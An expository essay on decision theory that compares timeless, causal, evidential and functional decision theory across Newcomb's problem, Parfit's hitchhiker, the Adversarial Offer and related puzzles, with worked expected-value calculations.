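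Yudkowsky adds that causal surgery can produce bad forecasts as well as bad choices. Suppose half of all players take one box, so box B is full in half of all games. An agent who takes both boxes and still believes box B has a 50% chance of being full will expect to win $501,000, but players who take both boxes win $101,000 on average. This is a fair criticism of anyone who takes her forecast directly from the surgery. It doesn't apply to a CDT agent who puts the chance that box B is full at 10% because she knows what she is about to do, although she still takes both boxes.

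### How accurate the predictor must be

Let *q* be the predictor's accuracy, again the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. A TDT agent takes only box B if

*q* × $1,000,000 > (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Adding *q* × $1,000,000 to both sides gives *q* × $2,000,000 > $1,001,000, so *q* must be greater than 0.5005, or 50.05%. At exactly that accuracy, both options are worth $500,500.

The threshold is so low because box A holds so little compared with box B. If box A holds *s* and box B may hold *L*, the TDT agent takes only box B when the predictor's accuracy exceeds ½ + *s*/(2*L*). With $500,000 in box A, she would leave it behind only if the predictor were more than 75% accurate. With $1,000,000 in box A, she would have no reason to leave it behind, however accurate the predictor was.

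The predictor's accuracy may differ between one-boxers and two-boxers. If it correctly predicts the choices of a share *q*₁ of one-boxers and a share *q*₂ of two-boxers, the TDT agent takes only box B when *q*₁ + *q*₂ is greater than 1 + *s*/*L*, which is 1.001 with the usual amounts. A predictor that always forecasts one-boxing is right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer, so the sum is exactly 1 and the TDT agent takes both boxes. In a town where 95% of people take one box, this predictor would be right 95% of the time, even though its forecasts do not depend on anyone's reasoning.

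### Why Joe cannot choose his father

TDT has to give a different answer for Joe, for whom choosing an academic career would be evidence that he carries the genes for Stu's disease. If he treated his father's identity the way a TDT agent treats the contents of box B, he would become an athlete to avoid the disease.

The difference arises because the TDT agent conditions on the known starting conditions of her decision computation before she varies its output. That is, she first takes into account everything she knows about the state she is reasoning from. Suppose Joe's knowledge that he would enjoy academic life makes him 70% confident that Stu is his father. His genes can influence his choice only through inclinations like this one, which he has already taken into account, so the choice itself gives him no further evidence about his father.

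Joe now sets the output of his reasoning to "academic" and then to "athlete". In his diagram, the output has an arrow to his career but none to his father, because his father did not predict Joe's reasoning or base anything on it. The 70% therefore appears in both sums, so the risk of disease cancels out and Joe chooses the career he prefers.

This resembles Ellery Eells's defence of EDT, except that his agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and a TDT agent takes only box B. Like Eells's agent, the TDT agent takes account of her state of mind at 7 a.m. But she has not yet worked out what her reasoning will conclude, and the prediction depends on that conclusion as well as on her state of mind.

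The same procedure explains why a TDT agent cares how the predictor works. If the predictor relies on a gene that happens to correlate with one-boxing, the gene plays the same role as Joe's father. The agent estimates the probability that she has the gene, uses that same probability to calculate the expected value of each choice, and takes both boxes.

Yudkowsky connects this two-step method with free will. In his view, a person's upbringing and education help determine who is making a decision, but the decision is up to that person. An agent takes account of who she is by conditioning on her starting state, then varies the output to consider what someone in that state should choose.

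### Updating before choosing

A TDT agent updates on her observations before she varies the output, because her formula conditions on the rest of the universe. Suppose a reliable witness tells her, just before she chooses, that the predictor was ill that morning and tossed a fair coin instead of studying her. She first removes the arrow from her output to the forecast in her diagram, and then varies the output. Box B has a 50% chance of being full whichever output she considers, so the expected value is $500,000 for taking only box B and $501,000 for taking both boxes. She therefore takes both.

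A UDT agent follows the policy that was best before she heard anything. That policy includes "take both boxes if the predictor tossed a coin", so she would also take both boxes here. UDT and TDT agents can choose differently when a predictor's behaviour depends on what an agent would do after some observation. A later section explains how a TDT agent can do worse because she updates first.

### Supposing that a computation gives a different output

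A deterministic computation has only one possible output from a given starting state. If a TDT agent is going to conclude "take only box B", then the statement that her computation yields "take both" is false in the same way as "123 × 456 = 56,086". To evaluate two-boxing, she still has to work out what would happen if that statement were true. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible. A CDT agent supposes only that her hand reaches for a different box, which may be false but is not a contradiction.

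Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that a theory for agents who are part of their own environment needs to make sense of counterpossibles, which are statements about what would happen if something impossible were true. They discuss one approach based on graphical models and another based on proof search. In the proof-based approach, a program looks for proofs of statements such as "if this program outputs *A*, the payoff is $1,000,000". In ordinary logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so a program that could prove it will not output *A* could also prove both that *A* would earn $1,000,000 and that *A* would earn nothing. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein describe logical counterfactuals as a promising path for future research.

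*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* uses the diagram to defend this method. While the agent is deliberating, she does not know what her computation will yield, just as the observer does not know the product of 123 and 456. When she performs surgery on the output node, she detaches it from whatever fixes its value and recalculates only what lies downstream, so she never derives mathematical consequences from false arithmetic. Yudkowsky also points out that Pearl's own surgery requires us to pretend that our acts are cut off from the rest of the universe. Nobody observes what would have happened otherwise, so in his view we may define such suppositions in whatever way produces a winning decision theory.

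Schwarz doubts that anyone has a workable account of such suppositions. He criticizes FDT, in which the agent supposes that the function FDT itself gives a different output. According to him, Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this supposition is mathematically false and call the lack of a method for handling it the main open question for their theory. At least the first two of his three reasons for concern also apply to TDT.

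Mathematicians already reason from impossible suppositions when they argue by contradiction. For example, they suppose that there is a largest prime number, derive an absurdity, and conclude that there isn't one. In such arguments they accept whatever follows from the supposition. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so by this standard it would be correct to say that if FDT recommended two boxes, box B would be empty, and also that it would contain a million dollars or a round square.

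Surgery on a diagram avoids this result because the agent recalculates only what she reaches by following the arrows, but she needs to know where the arrows go. Yudkowsky admits that TDT has gaps here, especially for computations that are imperfectly correlated or that reason about one another without an exact simulation. Most realistic predictors would be of one of these kinds. He replies that CDT has a similar gap, since its defenders usually take the probabilities of their counterfactuals as given, and that a philosophical puzzle normally specifies the causal structure. That is a reasonable answer for Newcomb's problem as he tells it, but it is less help to an agent who has to decide whether a stranger's guess about her depends on her reasoning at all.

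Schwarz is also concerned that the agent breaks a classical rule of probability, which requires anyone certain of the axioms of arithmetic to be certain of everything they imply. The agent breaks this rule when it keeps the axioms while supposing that a computation gives an output it does not give. Schwarz raises this because Yudkowsky and Soares claim that they can adapt a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives a causal form of expected utility from constraints on rational preference. Joyce's theorem assumes that probabilities stay coherent when the agent supposes something. The observer who has not yet multiplied 123 by 456 breaks the same rule, so the difficulty arises for anyone with limited time to calculate. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that Joyce's theorem can be adapted still needs a proof.

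Schwarz also asks whether an agent who supposes that FDT recommends a different act in one problem may hold fixed what it recommends in another. If she may not, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of some other act in an unrelated situation. TDT starts more narrowly, with a node that represents one computation and its starting conditions, but it also needs a rule for which other computations change with that node.

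He suggests a simpler supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses *A* in the present decision problem". This could be true, since some possible agents do choose *A*. It is also close to what Gloria considers as she goes through the decision-types, and it seems to be enough for Newcomb's problem, where the predictor responds to the kind of choice an agent makes. It may not be enough for two agents who reason alike but have never had contact, as the calculators illustrate. If we suppose that the calculator on Mars is the kind that shows 56,086, we will naturally conclude that it is faulty and that the one on Venus still shows 56,088. To conclude that both displays would change, we have to suppose that the product itself is different, which is mathematically false.

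## The objection that such problems reward irrationality

One-boxers treat their greater winnings in Newcomb's problem as evidence that they reason better. Causal decision theorists have offered other explanations for the difference since the 1970s.

### The argument from wealth

Written out in full, the taunt "If you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" becomes an argument with four premises:

1. One-boxers and two-boxers want the same thing, which is to leave with as much money as possible.
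2. One-boxers reliably leave with far more, and everyone knows this beforehand.
3. One-boxers do better because of how they choose, and not because of some other advantage.
4. If two groups want the same thing, and one reliably gets more of it because of how its members choose, then its members choose more rationally.

It follows that one-boxers choose more rationally than two-boxers.

Both sides accept that the agents want money and that one-boxers get more of it. They disagree about whether the one-boxers' choices explain their winnings. The argument works only if the choices do explain the winnings, as the Newcomb's Soda case in *Timeless Decision Theory* shows.

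In a clinical trial, each subject drinks either Soda A or Soda B without knowing which. Soda A produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and Soda B produces an unconscious desire for vanilla. Each subject then chooses chocolate or vanilla ice cream. Everyone who drank Soda A will receive $1,000,000 after the study, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream will receive $1,000. In earlier trials, 90% of the people who chose chocolate had drunk Soda A, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk Soda B.

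People who choose chocolate therefore average $900,000, and people who choose vanilla average $101,000. One-boxers and two-boxers get the same averages when the predictor is 90% accurate, but nobody in the trial predicted anything. A subject who chooses chocolate in the hope of a million dollars gives up $1,000 and gains nothing by it, so Yudkowsky thinks she should choose vanilla.

Yudkowsky put Newcomb's problem and the soda trial to four friends who had never heard of Newcomb's problem. Three of them took only box B, and all four settled on vanilla, although one first said chocolate. The sample is small, as Yudkowsky admits, but it suggests that some one-boxers are not simply choosing whatever the richest people chose. To defend the argument from wealth, one-boxers have to explain why the million dollars depends on the choice in Newcomb's problem but not in the soda trial.

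### Rachel and Irene

Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two early defenders of CDT, answered the taunt in 1978. They thought Newcomb's problem showed that if someone is very good at predicting behaviour and pays well for predicted irrationality, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded". On this view, the predictor is like someone who pays people to believe that the sky is green. People might be glad to have the belief and the money, but the payment would not make the belief true.

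Gibbard and Harper also argued that the taunt proves too much, because it would equally support someone who can already see the million dollars and still leaves the extra thousand behind, which they found absurd. A later section covers this version of the problem.

David Lewis's answer was that two-boxers never had a chance at the million. The philosopher James Joyce developed a similar answer in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), using two characters called Rachel and Irene. Each may take or refuse $1,000. A psychologist has already put $1,000,000 in the bank account of anyone he expects to refuse. Irene refuses and is rich, while Rachel takes the $1,000 and is not. If the psychologist has predicted both correctly, their options look like this:

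| | Refuses the $1,000 | Takes the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Irene** | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| **Rachel** | $0 | $1,000 |

When Irene asks Rachel why she isn't rich, Rachel replies that she is not the kind of person the psychologist expects to refuse money. Rachel knew this about herself, so she had good reason to think her account was empty. The $1,000 was the most she could get whatever she did, so she took it. Irene had better options than Rachel but chose the worse of her two.

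Irene then asks whether Rachel wishes she were the type who refuses the $1,000. Joyce thinks Rachel should admit that she does, since being that type would have made her rich. But she can wish this and still think that a person of either type should take the $1,000. In Joyce's words, she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice".

According to this answer, the two women differ in wealth because of what was in their accounts before they chose, not because of how they choose.

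### A predictor with no interest in reasons

Yudkowsky replies that the predictor responds to an agent's decision, not her reasons. All two-boxers therefore do badly, including Ellery Eells's evidential agent.

Yudkowsky thinks the CDT agent's complaint about the predictor is no better than that of a person who always picks the option that comes first alphabetically. She might complain that nature is unfair to her, because in most real problems the best option does not come first. Yudkowsky would not accept this excuse, because she would do just as well as anyone else if she picked the better option.

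Yudkowsky also argues that Rachel wishes only that she were someone who would refuse the money, for whatever reason. She does not wish for different genes or for any particular way of reasoning. She envies Irene as a carrier of the gene for throat abscesses might envy people without it, except that a carrier cannot decide to have different genes, while Rachel envies Irene for something Irene decides. In his view, CDT agents go wrong by treating their own decision-type as a fixed part of their background.

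A causal theorist will answer that it is already fixed when Rachel chooses. The psychologist has studied her and made his deposits, and she cannot change the evidence he used.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that Newcomb's problem "doesn't punish rational agents; it punishes two-boxers". They grant that "this problem rewards irrationality" can explain why a bad theory does well in an isolated case, provided there is separate evidence that the theory is bad. There is plenty of such evidence against the alphabetical rule. Against EDT, they find it in the lesion problem, where a simple evidential agent gives up smoking although this does nothing for her health. But an FDT agent smokes in the lesion problem, so it provides no such evidence against FDT, even though she takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Anyone who explains her winnings as a reward for irrationality is therefore assuming that one-boxing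 is irrational, which is what the two sides disagree about.

This is a good reply to anyone who relies only on the charge of irrationality. But causal theorists also have the dominance argument, which does not start by assuming that one-boxers are irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares think it was reasonable to fall back on dominance when CDT and EDT were the only choices, since each earned less than the other on some problems. They see less need for it if a third theory does well on both kinds of problem.

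Causal theorists can also compare one-boxing with Joe giving up an academic career. Gibbard and Harper held that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as King Solomon's choice about whether to send for another man's wife. Sending for her would be evidence of a coming revolt but would not cause one.

Yudkowsky answers that a CDT agent would herself treat the two kinds of problem differently if offered a binding contract. She would sign a contract to take one box before the forecast, but she would refuse a contract to give up smoking in the lesion problem because it would not improve her chances of survival. She can reply that she is choosing after the predictor has made its forecast, when this difference no longer exists.

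### Equal opportunity

Joyce's remark about Irene's options has led to the more general question of when it is fair to compare agents' winnings. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells imagine that each agent chooses alone in a room with the boxes. People who consistently one-box nearly always choose in a room that holds over a million dollars, where even the worse option is worth $1,000,000, while people who consistently two-box nearly always choose in a room that holds $1,000.

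Spencer and Wells call this "unequal environmental fortune". In their view it fully explains why one-boxers end up richer, because someone who chooses badly in rich rooms can easily make more than someone who chooses well in poor ones. (Wells pursues the point in a separate paper, *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*.)

They do think winnings count when the rooms are equally rich, and illustrate this with a problem called the Semi-Frustrater. An agent must press a white button or a black one, and she receives whatever is in the box connected to it. One box holds $100 and the other is empty. A predictor has tried to put the $100 in the box she will not choose. She earns an extra $5 if she presses the button with her right hand. But the predictor scanned only half of her brain, so it is 90% reliable about right-handed presses and only 50% reliable about left-handed ones.

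On average, people who use their right hand win $15:

0.1 × $100 + $5 = $15

People who use their left hand win $50:

0.5 × $100 = $50

A CDT agent uses her right hand because, whichever box holds the $100, pressing a given button with her right hand gets her $5 more than pressing it with her left. Spencer and Wells are two-boxers, but they say a rational agent would use her left hand. Every room in this problem holds exactly $105, so they attribute the left-handers' greater winnings to better choices.

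This is a large concession, because it means an agent may rationally choose an option that is worse whatever the predictor has done. Spencer and Wells therefore need another reason to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They argue that CDT's calculation can guide an agent only if she can know both which option she will choose and that this option comes out best. She can know both about taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem, but she can't in the Semi-Frustrater, because once she is confident that she will press the white button with her right hand, she has good evidence that the money is in the black box.

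Whether one-boxers have better opportunities depends on what is held fixed. Spencer and Wells hold fixed what is in the room when the agent chooses. Yudkowsky holds fixed the function from decisions to prospects, which is the same for everyone. Anyone who is going to take only box B has a 90% chance of finding it full, and Rachel would probably have had Irene's options if she had been going to do the same. The causal theorist treats the money in the room as part of the agent's circumstances, while Yudkowsky treats it as part of what her decision earns. Requiring equal opportunity therefore doesn't settle the dispute, because the two sides will disagree about which opportunities are equal.

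### Whether winning is the right standard

The argument from wealth also assumes that results are a good test of rationality. The philosopher Ledwig, whom Yudkowsky quotes, complained in 2000 that people kept arguing for one-boxing without a formal decision theory. Yudkowsky wants a formal theory too, but he answers that winning matters more than having one. In his view, the aim in Newcomb's problem is to leave with the most money, just as the aim of science is to find the truth and not to be scientific.

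Yudkowsky and Soares think everyone can agree that it would be great news if a beloved daughter followed FDT, because she would get more of what she wants. They add that if CDT were nevertheless the correct theory of rationality, a caring parent might have to keep her from learning it.

Joyce's answer to Irene also applies here. The news about the daughter is good because it is evidence that predictors have filled her boxes, and a parent can welcome it without approving of her choices. Preston Greene's view lies between these positions, since he accepts success as evidence for a theory but denies that EDT's success in Newcomb's problem generalizes.

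Yudkowsky is particularly suspicious of arguments that reject a decision because it seems absurd. He imagines a woman called Abby, who chooses sensibly unless she has exactly four options, in which case she takes the one that comes first alphabetically. Suppose she can have a 50% chance of $1,000, a 90% chance of $10,000, a 10% chance of $10 or an 8% chance of $100. She takes the 8% chance because "eight" comes first, and every other choice feels absurd to her.

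Abby can discover her mistake by looking at her results. If somebody removed the 10% chance of $10, which she would never want, she would choose the 90% chance of $10,000 and be about $9,000 better off on average. She could then prefer a different rule even if following it still felt wrong.

The example shows that a feeling of absurdity can come from the rule in question. It is less clear that CDT is like Abby's rule. Her rule has no justification that holds up under even brief thought, while many philosophers have thought about dominance for decades and still accept it, knowing full well which agents get rich.

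### What deciding is for

Yudkowsky also considers what he calls a categorical objection to every problem that is not action-determined. According to this objection, the purpose of deciding is to compare the effects of possible acts and bring about the best ones. A predictor that responds to a decision before anyone acts on it gives deciding an effect outside that purpose. Similarly, the purpose of belief is to help us predict things and so guide our acts. If somebody paid people according to whether they believed the sky was blue or green, people with strange beliefs would prosper, but we would learn nothing from their success about how to form beliefs.

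He answers with a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's car breaks down at midnight in the desert, and the only other driver nearby is a stranger. He has no money with him, so he promises to pay her a large reward once she has taken him home. But he never does anything that is worse for himself, and paying her once he is home would be worse for him, so he knows that he will break his promise. He also cannot lie convincingly, so the driver knows it too, and she leaves him in the desert.

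In Yudkowsky's version, the rescue costs the driver $20 in food and gas, and the reward is $100. A selfish driver gains $80 by rescuing someone who will pay and loses $20 by rescuing someone who won't, so she should stop only if she thinks the chance of payment is above 20%. She doesn't need to disapprove of selfish people or even think of the hitchhiker as a moral agent. Yudkowsky compares her to someone sorting heavy boxes, some of which produce $100 when carried out of the desert.

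Yudkowsky and Soares raise the stakes. Their driver wants $1,000 and can detect lies with 99% accuracy, and being stranded costs the hitchhiker the equivalent of $1,000,000. If the driver is equally good at recognizing honest promises, the expected losses are:

- a hitchhiker who will pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990
- a hitchhiker who won't pay: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

A CDT agent who reached the city would see nothing to gain by paying. An EDT agent wouldn't pay either, because she would already know she was safe. Both therefore usually stay in the desert. A later section covers the harder question of whether a TDT agent pays once she knows she has arrived.

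The story is a good answer to the complaint that only a contrived problem could reward a disposition. Drivers, employers and lenders have ordinary reasons to guess what people will do, and nobody in the story sets out to reward irrationality. But the story doesn't show that paying is rational. Parfit's hitchhiker says he would have been better off being trustworthy, and a CDT agent can agree. She would gladly become trustworthy before the driver looks at her. She only denies that she would have a reason to pay if she were safely home and still free to choose.

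### Reputation and blushing

In real life, a CDT agent often has a reason to pay. If other drivers will hear that she paid, paying today may cause somebody to rescue her next year. Similarly, if she expected to play Newcomb's problem again, she could one-box, giving up $1,000 now to make the predictor more likely to put $1,000,000 in box B next time. Perhaps, then, reputation explains everything in Parfit's story that resembles real life, and the story is no problem for causal theorists.

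Yudkowsky accepts that CDT handles reputation correctly, but he gives two reasons why this may not be enough. The first is that some predictors may not rely on past behaviour at all. Suppose the predictor is 90% accurate about each choice and, once we know an agent's current choice, her earlier choices give us no further information about whether box B is full. One-boxing today then has no effect on tomorrow's forecast, so a CDT agent takes both boxes in every round.

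The other difficulty arises when the agent knows that the games will end. If there are five rounds, she has no later rounds to consider in the fifth, so she will take both boxes, and a predictor who understands her will leave box B empty. Nothing she does in the fourth round can change that, so she will take both boxes then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Yudkowsky points out that this argument works for any known upper limit on the number of rounds, however large. It assumes that the predictor follows her reasoning and doesn't simply count her past choices.

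The same applies to the hitchhiker in the desert. CDT can handle a driver who looks up the hitchhiker's record online. If the driver also notices a blush or a slight stutter, the hitchhiker's disposition has affected the outcome directly. Yudkowsky likes to imagine the driver as Paul Ekman, a psychologist who spent decades learning to read small facial movements.

Yudkowsky concedes, however, that a realistic version of the story is not decision-determined. Some people may blush more than others because of how they reason, and some sincerely believe that they will pay but are wrong. A hitchhiker with this mistaken belief might do best of all, because she could convince the driver, reach the city and then keep her $100. He therefore calls the real problem decision-contaminated, meaning that decisions affect how others treat the agent, but so do other facts about her. This weakens his case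 somewhat, because the argument that nobody can beat Gloria covers only problems that depend solely on decisions, not the most realistic example he offers.

### How much dependence matters

Few people are as easy to read as Parfit's hitchhiker, but Yudkowsky thinks this makes no difference in principle. If the way others treat us depends on our dispositions by even 0.0001, he argues, CDT is the wrong way to calculate expected utility. Setting a minimum size for the influences an agent considers would make sense only if considering smaller ones made the agent do worse on other problems, and he does not think it would.

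Newcomb's problem shows how little this may change in practice. Suppose the predictor does 0.0001 better than chance, so that it is right 50.01% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers. A TDT agent calculates:

- only box B: 0.5001 × $1,000,000 = $500,100
- both boxes: 0.4999 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $500,900

The TDT agent takes both boxes, as a CDT agent would. They disagree only about how much more this is worth than taking box B alone: the CDT agent thinks $1,000, and the TDT agent thinks $800. With a predictor this weak, the TDT agent would take only box B if it held more than $5,000,000.

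A very small dependence can matter when one stake is much larger than the other. If being stranded is as bad as losing $1,000,000, raising the chance of rescue by 0.0001 is worth $100, the amount Yudkowsky's driver charges.

Yudkowsky adds that some choices are continuous, such as how much money to put into a project, so even a tiny change in expected utility slightly changes the best choice. This is true, but the resulting loss is often negligible. Suppose a CDT agent chooses a number *x* and believes her payoff is 10*x* − *x*², so she picks 5. If her disposition also affects how others treat her, and this adds 0.0001*x* to her payoff, the best choice is 5.00005. By choosing 5 she loses one four-hundred-millionth of a unit.

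So the claim is sound as a criticism of CDT's formula, but it gives most people little practical reason to abandon CDT. A causal theorist might also reply that TDT has a problem of its own, since a TDT agent has to reason about what would happen if her computation gave an output that it does not give, and nobody has a complete account of how to do this.

At the end of this part of *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky claims only that CDT is reflectively inconsistent on a class of problems that includes some real ones. He writes that he cannot say he has shown CDT to be irrational, or Gloria to be more rational than a CDT agent, and he leaves readers to judge how relevant this inconsistency is to rationality.

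### Paying not to know

Some criticisms of CDT do not compare the agent's winnings with anyone else's. One relies on a common principle in economics that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. Yudkowsky and Soares use this principle against EDT, because EDT agents would sometimes pay to avoid learning something. A CDT agent can have a similar problem if she does not know whether the predictor moves before or after her.

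The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a suitable predictor in 2001. Half the time, it fills or empties box B in advance, based on a forecast. The other half, it waits until the agent has chosen, then puts $1,000,000 in box B if she left box A behind. Suppose its forecasts are 90% accurate and account for whether she will know which kind of game she is playing.

If she doesn't know, CDT favours taking only box B. There is a 50% chance that leaving box A will cause the million to appear, and this is worth far more than $1,000. If she learns that the predictor has already moved, she takes both boxes. If she learns that it is waiting, she takes only box B. Her average winnings are:

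| | Predictor moved first | Predictor waits | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **She does not know the order** | $900,000 | $1,000,000 | $950,000 |
| **She knows the order** | $101,000 | $1,000,000 | $550,500 |

Before the predictor makes any forecast, a CDT agent would therefore pay up to $399,500 to stay ignorant. A TDT agent always takes only box B, so she averages $950,000 either way and would pay nothing.

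The causal theorist can reasonably reply that the agent is paying to influence the forecast, just as she would pay for a contract that forced her to one-box. Once the time for a forecast has passed, she would like to know whether the predictor has moved, because she could then collect an extra $1,000 in half of all games. The information is therefore worth $500 under CDT. The usual claim about the value of information assumes that nobody else changes their behaviour because of what the agent is going to know, but this predictor does. The case therefore adds little to the earlier point about binding oneself in advance, although it is awkward for anyone who thinks that a rational agent should never need to avoid learning facts.

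### The Adversarial Offer

In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent makes less than a one-boxer but loses nothing, and she would never pay more than $1,000 to play if she expected box B to be empty. A stronger challenge would be a case in which she gives money to someone else when she could walk away. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes such a case, called the Adversarial Offer.

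A seller offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may buy one of them or neither, but not both. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy:

| Seller's prediction | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **He will buy box 1** | $0 | $3 |
| **He will buy box 2** | $3 | $0 |
| **He will buy nothing** | $3 | $3 |

Both believe that her prediction is 75% accurate, so whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing $3 and is worth $0.75 on average. He pays $1 for it and so loses $0.25 on average. He would do better to buy nothing, as an EDT agent does. Gloria would also buy nothing, since she compares an expected loss of $0.25 with no loss.

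A CDT agent buys a box. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy nothing, box 1 or box 2. Since his choice cannot affect what she did yesterday, he uses the same probabilities for every option:

- chance that box 1 contains $3: *p*₀ + *p*₂
- chance that box 2 contains $3: *p*₀ + *p*₁

The three probabilities add up to 1, so these two chances add up to 1 + *p*₀, and at least one of them is 50% or more. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him, so buying it for $1 brings an expected profit of at least $0.50. Once he has paid, he will realize that the box he chose is probably empty.

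Lewis's and Joyce's replies do not help the buyer here. At least one box always contains $3, so he could always have made $2 or kept his dollar. He therefore cannot say that the seller reserved the money for other people. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a problem that only pays followers of one theory less than others does not by itself make anyone lose money voluntarily, as this one does. They add that few people will ever meet Newcomb's predictor, whereas anyone who can predict CDT agents has a financial motive to make them this offer.

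### How a causal theorist might respond

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several defences a causal theorist might give, including that nobody could predict the buyer well enough. But the seller needs only a slight advantage over chance. If she is right 55% of the time, she can profit by putting any amount between $2.00 and about $2.22 in the boxes instead of $3. People are often predictable even when they try not to be. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer were a deterministic computer program, a seller who knew its source code could predict it perfectly.

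The buyer might toss a coin to choose between the boxes. If the seller could not foresee the toss, the buyer would find $3 at least half the time and make a profit. However, CDT never gives him a strict preference for tossing a coin, so some CDT agents would not do it. The seller could also watch for coin tosses and empty both boxes if she saw one. Randomizing would then lose him money, so he would go back to choosing a box himself.

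Another defence is that CDT was never meant for problems like this, so testing it here is like testing how a car performs underwater. Oesterheld and Conitzer admit they can say little in response, but they doubt that many decision theorists will find this defence attractive. The offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to demonstrate CDT's merits.

They also extend the offer so that the loss becomes certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer can't bind himself on Monday to refuse the boxes. He foresees that he will buy one on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25, so under CDT he pays the $0.20. He could have kept all his money by refusing on both days. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

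A causal theorist may reply that it is sometimes reasonable to see a choice differently at different times. A CDT agent favors one-boxing before the forecast and two-boxing after it, and most decision theorists do not regard this change as decisive against CDT. EDT agents also change their minds when they can see into the boxes. But in those cases something happens in between, such as the forecast that ends the agent's influence over box B. Here the seller made her prediction on Sunday, and nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer advise caution about arguments that involve several decisions, but the argument from the single offer involves only one.

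The most promising response may be to revise CDT. Some causal theorists require an option to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best to the agent once she is sure she will choose it. No option in the Adversarial Offer is ratifiable. If the buyer were sure he would buy box 1, he would prefer box 2, and if he were sure he would buy nothing, he would expect both boxes to be full and would prefer to buy one. Under another revision, the buyer acts on Tuesday according to the plan CDT would have favoured on Monday. This lets him avoid paying the $0.20, but he still buys a box when the seller makes only the single offer.

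A third revision works better. The buyer considers several sets of probabilities instead of one, including a set on which box 1 is probably empty and another on which box 2 probably is. He judges each option by the set that makes it look worst. Buying either box then looks like a loss, so he buys nothing. In Newcomb's problem, he still takes both boxes, because doing so is worth $1,000 more whatever probability he gives to box B being full.

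Spencer and Wells reach a similar combination of verdicts with a different argument. In a problem they call the Frustrater, an agent may take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that together contain $100. If a predictor expected her to take a particular box, it put all $100 in the other one, and if it expected her to take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. Her expected values for the two boxes must add up to $100, so at least one is $50 or more, and under CDT she should take a box. Spencer and Wells think she should take the envelope, because whichever box she chooses will probably be empty.

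Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. It is a more serious problem for that theory than the argument from wealth, because the buyer loses money he could have kept. But someone who accepts it can still be a two-boxer if she drops the claim that a rational agent always maximizes CDT's expected utility with a single set of probabilities.

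## Problems on which other agents outscore timeless decision theory

The seller in the Adversarial Offer makes money from CDT agents because she can predict their choices from their decision rule. TDT is also a rule, and anyone who knows it well enough can arrange boxes so that its followers leave with less than other agents. Yudkowsky accepts that a predictor could do this by checking which theory each player follows, as with Quenya and theory Q, and he sets such problems aside as rigged. Problems in which nobody checks the player's theory are harder to set aside.

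### The simulated agent

In 2012 a contributor to the forum LessWrong published two such problems. One uses the boxes from Newcomb's problem. A predictor known to be truthful tells the player that, before she came in, it simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem, but it does not say what that agent chose. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent took only that box, and left it empty if the agent took both. Box A holds $1,000 in either case.

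A player who follows TDT reasons as she would in Newcomb's problem, except that the simulated agent's choice replaces the forecast. She expects $1,000,000 if she takes only box B and $1,000 if she takes both, so she takes only box B and receives $1,000,000.

Agents who follow other theories get more. A CDT agent takes both boxes without needing to know what is in them. An EDT agent who understands TDT can work out that the simulated agent took only box B, so she knows that box B is full and takes both. Each gets $1,001,000. The gap grows with the amount in box A, since a TDT agent will leave behind anything less than $1,000,000. If box A held $999,999, the TDT agent would still get $1,000,000, while the others would get $1,999,999.

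The announcement looks circular, because the simulated agent has to hear it too, and no simulation was run before that one. A truthful predictor could instead say that the listener either is the simulated agent or is choosing after the simulation has ended. This does not require an endless series of simulations, because the announcement leaves out the simulated agent's choice, and a TDT agent can reach her own choice without knowing it.

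The problem can also make a TDT agent reflectively inconsistent. Suppose she learns about the game in advance and can rewrite her own code. If the simulated agent can do the same, she should not become a CDT agent, because the simulated agent would become one too and take both boxes, leaving her with $1,000. But if the simulated agent cannot rewrite itself, she gains $1,000 by becoming an agent that takes both boxes. In that version, she would prefer a different decision procedure to her own, as a CDT agent does before Newcomb's problem.

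### Ten boxes

The other problem has ten boxes, numbered 1 to 10. One holds $1,000,000, the rest are empty, and a player may take only one. Beforehand, the predictor simulated a TDT agent in this problem many times, worked out which box that agent was least likely to take, and put the money there. If several boxes tied, it chose the one with the lowest number.

A TDT agent who always took the same box would always lose. She does better by choosing at random, if the predictor can learn her probabilities but cannot foresee a particular draw. Her best plan is to choose each box with 10% probability. All ten boxes then tie, so the predictor puts the money in box 1, and she wins $100,000 on average. Any other agent can work out that the money is in box 1 and win $1,000,000 every time.

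No other way of randomizing would help her. Her probabilities of taking each of the *n* boxes add up to 1, so they cannot all be greater than 1/*n*. Her chance of finding the money is the smallest of these probabilities, so it is at most 1/*n*. With 1,000 boxes, her chance would be at most one in a thousand.

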